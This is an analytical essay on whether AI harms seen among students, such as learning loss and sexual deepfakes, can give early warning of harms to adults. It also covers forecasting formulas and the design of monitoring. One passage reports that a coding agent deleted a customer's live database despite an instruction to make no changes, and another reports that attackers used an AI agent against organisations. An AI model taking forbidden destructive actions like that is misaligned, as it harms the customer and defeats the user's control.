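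Some forms of guidance seem to help. In a trial in Taiwan, 770 high school pupils used the same AI tutor for a programming course. Pupils whose practice problems adapted to their behaviour later scored 0.15 standard deviations higher when working without help than pupils who followed a fixed order. In an American middle school trial, an AI tutor improved results on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

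Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. One might expect the opposite from the Turkish result. Adults who volunteer for a study may read an explanation that a 15-year-old would skip, but the review finds too little evidence to say which features matter most.

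There is also evidence of harm outside experiments. The study of the ALEKS mathematics platform found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on graphing problems. They also did worse on word problems relative to graphing problems in supervised tests. The test results make the evidence of harm more convincing than a fall in study time alone, which could mean that students were working faster. Rismanchian, who led the study, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

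Workers who are learning something new run the same risk. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The Turkish paper had appeared in July 2024, so an employer who took it seriously would have had 18 months' notice. However, the developers' experiment was much smaller than the Turkish one. Workers may also well have been learning less since 2023 without anyone measuring it.

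### Doctors and polyps

Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. The pupils in Turkey hadn't mastered the mathematics before they got the chatbot, whereas an experienced doctor may become worse at something she has done thousands of times.

Concern that adults lose skills by relying on automation is much older than chatbots. Bastani and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly if it failed.

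The best-known AI example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for growths that can become cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen. A 2025 Polish study examined procedures done without this help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of these procedures before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely.

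That is a large fall, but the study only compared two periods and had no control group of similar hospitals without AI. If the patients in the second period were healthier, doctors would have found fewer growths even with no loss of skill. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

A more recent trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they had AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, that last rate was no different from their starting level.

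The Norwegian trial doesn't fully contradict the Polish study. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as big as the Polish one. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Both studies are about software that marks spots on a video, so they are weak evidence about lawyers who have a chatbot draft contracts.

The Polish procedures took place between September 2021 and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed and about two years before the Turkish lessons, but the results were published in 2025, a year after the Turkish ones. If the Polish result is right, doctors were losing skill before students were.

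### Sexual images faked with AI

Harm from sexual deepfakes clearly did not appear first among young people. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. In April 2018 people who wanted to silence the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated a faked sexual video of her. By 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked such material, had counted 14,678 faked videos online. It classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent, and the people in the videos it examined on pornographic sites were all women.

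Early targets of sexual deepfakes were often celebrities because the software needed many pictures of a face, along with a powerful computer and some skill. But in 2020 researchers found a bot on the messaging app Telegram that had made fake nudes from photographs of more than 100,000 women, many of them private individuals. Some of the pictures appeared to show girls under 18, which suggests that minors were among the victims before schools noticed the problem.

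The best-known school cases came in autumn 2023. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, boys used an app to turn ordinary social media photos of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, into naked images. A court later put 15 children on probation for a year. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey discovered that boys had shared similar images of them.

Surveys soon showed that these weren't isolated incidents. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 15% of high school students knew of a faked sexual image of someone connected with their school in the previous school year. Many students can hear of the same image, so this figure isn't the share who were victims. A survey by Thorn, a child protection charity, is a better measure of that. Published in 2025, it covered 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 6% said someone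 had made such an image of them.

In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, published in 2024, 2.2% said they had been victims. The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries, so they don't establish that young people face nearly three times the risk. They suggest that young people were at least as likely as adults to have been victims.

This harm spread to schools much as other products did, with teenagers using the software once it was cheap, ran on a phone and needed nobody's permission. A forecaster could have predicted the school cases from what had already happened to adult women. Waiting for a warning from schools would have meant recognizing the harm six years late. The problem has also continued outside schools. In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok digitally undress women and, less often, children in photographs.

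### Harms that students could hardly have shown first

Some harms require money, access or authority that students don't have.

Fraud against companies is one harm that did not appear first among young users. In 2019 criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. Early in 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. Teenagers cannot authorise such payments, so criminals had no reason to try the method on schools first. Criminals do blackmail teenagers with faked explicit images, but a company would have learned little about its own payment procedures from those cases.

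Professionals were also the first to find software flaws with AI. In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent had found a previously unknown and exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release, but the same ability is valuable to attackers. How soon AI finds flaws that experts have missed depends mainly on what the models can do, so the number of computer science students who ask chatbots to find mistakes in their homework doesn't help predict it.

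Autonomous agents can cause accidents only when they have permission to change something important. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Agents can also help attackers, as when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, according to a report by Anthropic that November. The nearest student equivalent is using an agent to take a course quiz, which may be cheating but doesn't put a company's records at risk.

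### Children are easier to watch

Even where a harm seems to reach children first, it may only have been noticed sooner in children than in adults. Parents and teachers see children every day, and many American schools run software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm. Charities such as Common Sense Media have surveyed children repeatedly. No comparable organisation regularly asks middle-aged adults whether they talk to a chatbot when they feel lonely.

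A simple model shows how much this can matter. If a group suffers $\lambda$ cases of a harm each month, and the chance that someone notices and reports any one of them is $q$, the average wait for the first report is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda q}$$

Suppose children and adults each suffer one case every two months, starting on the same day. If people report half of the children's cases and a tenth of the adults' cases, the first report about a child comes after 4 months on average, and the first about an adult after 20. The harms would appear to have started 16 months earlier among children, although they started at the same time in both groups.

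Adults don't see everything that children do. RAND found that most young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult about the most recent time. So the difference in $q$ may be smaller for private conversations than for schoolwork.

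This bias can't explain why faked images and reported deaths involved adults first, because closer monitoring would have made children's cases look earlier. It is a bigger problem for the evidence on learning, because schools test all students without help several times a year, while few employers ever check what their staff can do without AI. The 18-month lead among students may therefore be partly or wholly due to more frequent testing.

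In the table, a harm is an early warning if good evidence of it appeared first among young users, and a miss if it reached adults first or had no real student equivalent.

| Harm | Among the young | Among adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning less with a chatbot | Large experiment in 2023, published in July 2024 | Small experiment, published in January 2026 | Early warning, though perhaps only because schools test more |
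| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Death in February 2024; surveys from 2025 | Death reported in March 2023; experiment published in 2025 | Roughly simultaneous |
| Losing an existing skill | No good evidence | Polish data from 2021 to 2022, published in 2025; no loss found in Norway | Miss, if the loss is real |
| Faked sexual images | School cases from autumn 2023; surveys from 2024 | Videos from late 2017; systematic count in 2019 | Miss, by about six years |
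| Large-scale fraud | Blackmail of individuals | Company frauds in 2019 and 2024 | Miss |
| AI-aided discovery of software flaws | None | SQLite flaw announced in November 2024 | Miss |
| Incidents with autonomous agents | Cheating in quizzes | Deleted database in July 2025; attacks reported that November | Miss |

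## What student data can add to forecasts of risk from AI in use

The number of people who use AI is only one of the things that determine how much harm it does. For one kind of harm over one year, the expected total is

$$H = U \times n \times h \times (1 - s)$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $n$ is the average number of uses per user, $h$ is the average harm that each use would do without safeguards, and $s$ is the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. Student surveys mostly measure the first two.

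Researchers use similar formulas to model deliberate misuse of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also includes a multiplier for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 when the public can send requests to the model over the internet and less than 1 when only approved customers can. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

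Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Loss of skill and emotional reliance probably resemble these risks more than they resemble a cyberattack. For such harms, the formula is mainly useful as a checklist of what a forecast has to include.

### How much each term matters

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and December 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If both changes applied to everyone, the number of uses would double. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that one model update led to about 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance. If a similar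 update cut the harm per use by as much, total harm would fall by 60% even with twice as many uses.

This is crude, since long-standing users may have settled habits and a response that meets OpenAI's standards could still make someone more dependent. But it shows that a forecast based on adoption alone could get even the direction of change wrong.

Multiplying average use by average harm can also miss most of the harm. Suppose 90 of 100 users each send 10 messages a week, and each message does one unit of harm. The other 10 users are already lonely and each send 100 messages a week, and each message does five units of harm. The true total is 5,900 units a week. The average user sends 19 messages, and the average harm per message across users is 1.4 units, so multiplying these averages by 100 users gives only 2,660. Student surveys are therefore more useful when they report who the heavy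 users are.

| Term | What student data can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Early growth in the use of free chatbots | How many organisations will adopt tools that need a budget or approval |
| Uses per user | How habits deepen once people have access | How often a particular job gives someone a reason to use AI |
| Harm per use | Effects on learning and, with good experiments, well-being | The cost of an error in a contract or a payment system |
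| Share prevented | How quickly people get round a restriction | How well a company's own checks work |

Students with phones can get round an AI block on school devices, and rewriting tools defeated early AI-text detectors. An employer planning similar controls could learn from both cases, even if its staff use AI for different work.

Student data are least useful for forecasting deliberate misuse, where the chance of success can change much faster than the number of users. Anterola and colleagues model some cyberattacks as chains in which every step has to work. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. If a better model raises each chance to 80%, the attack works 33% of the time, and the expected harm rises tenfold even if the number of users stays the same.

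### How to score a warning

Economists who study financial crises have long had to decide which warnings to trust. In *The Twin Crises*, Kaminsky and Reinhart (1999) found that banking problems typically come before a currency crisis. They treat an indicator as giving a signal when it crosses a set threshold, and count the signal as correct if a crisis follows within a set period.

They scored indicators by their "noise-to-signal ratio", which compares false alarms with correct ones. If a signal appears in a share $a$ of the cases where a crisis follows and a share $b$ of the cases where none does, the ratio is $b/a$. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that the signal is worthless, because it appears equally often whether or not a crisis follows.

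We can use the same two shares to work out how much a signal should change a forecast. The new probability is the share of signals that are correct, just as it is for an AI-text detector's flags.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a harm seen among students will spread to the wider population within two years. From past cases, she believes that a certain signal in student data appears for 80% of the harms that spread and 40% of those that don't. Of 100 such harms, 30 would spread, and 24 of those would show the signal. Of the 70 that wouldn't spread, 28 would also show it. So 24 of the 52 harms with the signal would spread, and seeing it should raise her forecast from 30% to about 46%.

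If the signal doesn't appear, the forecast should fall to 12.5%, because only 6 of the 48 harms without a signal become general. If the signal appeared for 80% of harms whether or not they became general, it would appear for 24 that do and 56 that don't. Seeing it would then leave her forecast unchanged at 30%, or 24 out of 80.

A rise in the probability of a harm from 30% to 46% may not change what anyone should do. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the harm. It must then cost less than 46% of that loss when the probability is 46%, and less than 12.5% when the probability is 12.5%. The signal therefore matters only for precautions that cost between 12.5% and 46% of the preventable loss. A school should take a cheaper precaution either way, and should wait for better evidence before taking a more expensive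 one.

A signal with a low ratio can still miss most harms. A stricter threshold might give a signal in only 10% of the cases where harm becomes general and 2% of the others. The ratio would improve to 0.2, and a signal would raise the forecast to 68%, but there would be no signal for nine in ten of the harms that become general.

For AI, nobody knows the values of $a$ and $b$. A list of harms that happened can help estimate $a$, but estimating $b$ requires a list of worrying trends among students that didn't lead to wider harm, and people rarely keep one. There are also few cases to count. If the signal had appeared in 8 of 10 cases that became general and 4 of 10 that didn't, $a$ could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and $b$ anywhere from 12% to 74%. Because these ranges overlap, the signal could even be more common before false alarms than before real harm.

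Forecasters also have to account for what they already know when they calculate the two rates. If adults' use of a product is rising quickly, student use may be high whether or not a harm follows, in which case the student figures add nothing. Even the economists, who had dozens of past crises to learn from, got mixed results. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that a system of this kind anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

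### Risks that reach firms and states first

Free chatbots reach students early, though adults have often adopted them at nearly the same time. Expensive agents, restricted models, and military and security systems reach firms and states first, so low student use is not evidence that they are safe. Suppose a company offers a new model only to fifty approved security firms. No students will use it whether or not it later does great damage, so a forecaster who put the chance of such damage at 30% should not change that estimate because students aren't using the model.

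*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* predicts that restricting access will reduce harm, all else being equal. But a restricted model may be much more capable than a public one, and a few skilled attackers can do a lot of damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers: launching more attacks, succeeding more often, and reaching larger and better-defended victims. A survey of AI use for homework provides no evidence about any of these. Tests of AI agents on simulated company networks provide better evidence, although a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

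Organisations can also come to depend on AI without any individual choosing it the way a student chooses a chatbot. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how simple cost-benefit analyses could lead companies, governments and armed forces to hand important decisions to AI if it seems more efficient or effective than people. Human supervisors might then struggle to check its work and turn to AI auditors as well. The first signs would be in procurement records and in who has to sign off a decision.

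| Risk | Who is exposed early | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on consumer chatbots | Students and other adults | Surveys by age, experiments |
| Beginners who don't learn a skill | Students, trainees | Tests taken without AI |
| Agents that damage company systems | Firms | Use by business function, incident reports |
| Cyberattacks with restricted models | Firms and states | Tests before release, access rules, attack data |
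| Military decisions made too quickly or without oversight | States | Procurement, audits, whistleblowers |

When firms adopt a tool before students do, problems at those firms may warn of risks to students. If a company's agents delete files they were told to leave alone, universities should want to know before they give similar agents access to students' coursework. Staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, would give universities time to find out.

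### A monitoring system that could work

A useful survey would ask the same questions every quarter of students, young workers who aren't enrolled, and older workers. Comparing students with the young workers would separate the effect of studying from the effect of being young. Each group would need about 770 randomly chosen people to detect a change of 5 percentage points from one quarter to the next, or about 4,800 to detect a change of 2 points. Researchers should also compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so that they don't mistake a drop in use during school holidays for a loss of interest, as some people did in summer 2023.

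The wording of survey questions has to stay fixed, because a new question can look like a surge in use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes this problem with the Census Bureau's change of wording in late 2025. If a question must change, the surveyors could give each version to half the sample for one quarter to measure how much of any jump comes from the wording.

Student surveys should cover tasks that workers also do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* measures AI use at three levels: the firm, the business function and the worker's task. A student survey could do the same for the university, the subject and the assignment. A history student and an insurance clerk could both answer the question "In the past seven days, did you use AI to shorten something you had written?" A follow-up question about whether they checked the result would give some evidence about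 harm per use.

Usage logs can show what people do without relying on their memory or honesty. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* gives regularly updated figures on topics and types of use by self-reported age, most recently for September 2026, but excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that its consumer data omit education accounts too, and so understate educational use. When a university gives its students ChatGPT Edu, their messages can move out of the consumer data, and a forecaster could mistake this for a decline. OpenAI's figures on how habits deepen also exclude everyone under 18, so surveys may be the only option for schoolchildren.

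Researchers can study logs without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's system *Clio* (2024) starts with a random sample of chats. One AI model notes the topic of each, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar chats. The system then discards very small groups, and another model checks the summaries for anything that could identify a person. These steps reduce the risk to privacy, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that an attacker can still extract private information from such summaries.

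Privacy protection can also hide rare harms. A problem that occurs once in 5,000 chats would turn up about 20 times in a sample of 100,000, so a system that discards groups of fewer than 50 chats would remove it. The sample would have to include at least 250,000 chats for the problem to reach that threshold.

Rare harms are hard to count even with full access to the data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be over a million people. Suppose that rate is correct, and that detection software catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Researchers can correct for the false flags if they know the false-flag rate exactly. If they think it is 0.9% instead of 1%, they will estimate that 0.26% of users are affected, and a small error in testing the software will look like a large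 rise in attachment. OpenAI cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

Incident reports add cases that surveys and logs miss, but they capture only part of the harm. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure covers more countries and includes spending on defence, so the two aren't directly comparable, but unreported losses are probably large. A monitoring system should include a survey of a random sample of people, covering whether they experienced a harm and whether they reported it. Otherwise, an increase in reporting after a publicity campaign would look like an increase in harm.

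Finally, forecasters should publish their predictions before the data arrive, with a date and an exact outcome. Around the turn of 2026, American firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau found use between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so the firms were probably somewhat too optimistic, though some still had a few weeks left in their six months. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for numerical predictions. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, everyone can see that the model needs revising, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute.

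One standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the invented example, a forecaster who always says 30% would average 0.21. One who says 46% after a signal and 12.5% without one would average 0.18. That is an improvement, but it would take many predictions to distinguish it from luck.

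### The case for acting early

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They divide it into avoiding harmful uses, defending against the initial harm when they occur, and remedying the damage afterwards. If students are learning less because chatbots do their exercises, a school can move some exercises into class (avoidance), ask students to explain their answers without AI (defence) and give extra lessons to those who fall behind (remedy). An employer could take similar steps with trainees.

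Early information gives people more time to act. When researchers expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before that ability had spread widely. By contrast, Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Some harms are also hard to reverse. A company that stops training junior staff for five years can't quickly produce experienced ones, so it would benefit from early warnings even if they were often wrong.

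Schools may also have tested ways to reduce a harm by the time employers face it. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers removed nearly all the harm to exam results. A firm could try a similar chatbot with its trainees for little money and drop it if it didn't help, so it wouldn't need to be confident that trainees would react like Turkish teenagers.

### Overreaction and surveillance

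The main objection is that people may overreact to warnings about children. Even in the invented example, where the signal is fairly good, 54% of warnings are false. If a government banned a product after every warning, most of its bans would be mistakes, and children would lose whatever benefits those products had.

Some young users describe such losses in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on AI companions. Some people felt that age restrictions took away something that helped them cope, and they wanted time to adjust and alternatives. One recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, with continued access to supportive uses. These accounts can't show how common such losses are, or whether the companions were good for the people who missed them. But they are a good reason to phase in restrictions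 and to offer other help before removing a chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to every night.

Monitoring can do harm even if it leads to no restrictions. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reports that about a dozen companies specialise in school surveillance, and that all but two monitor students around the clock. Poorer children may get less privacy because they are more likely to depend on school devices, which tend to track students more than personal ones do. The Knight Institute, which has gone to court over school surveillance, describes software that flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*. In other cases monitoring revealed private details about students' sexuality. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* reports that immigration officers have contacted students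 after monitoring software flagged their activity.

Forecasting doesn't require this kind of surveillance. A forecaster needs to know that 12% of pupils rely on a chatbot for some purpose, but doesn't need their names. An alert that a particular child may be suicidal does require identifying the child, but that is a separate service with its own benefits and risks. Schools and AI companies should keep the two apart, because pupils have good reason to lie in a survey if they think honest answers could reach the head teacher or the police. Age checks can also distort the data. One person in the study of AI companions stopped using a platform after it asked for face verification, because they feared being hacked or identified, and people who leave for that reason disappear from the platform's data.

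Protecting teenagers also doesn't depend on whether their experience predicts anyone else's. If good evidence shows that a chatbot encourages 14-year-olds to harm themselves, its developer should fix it immediately, even if no adult is ever affected. The uncertainty about prediction matters when an employer or a government wants to impose rules on adults because of what has happened to children. The employer or government should first look for the same harm in adults, unless the precaution requires little money or effort or waiting would make the damage permanent.
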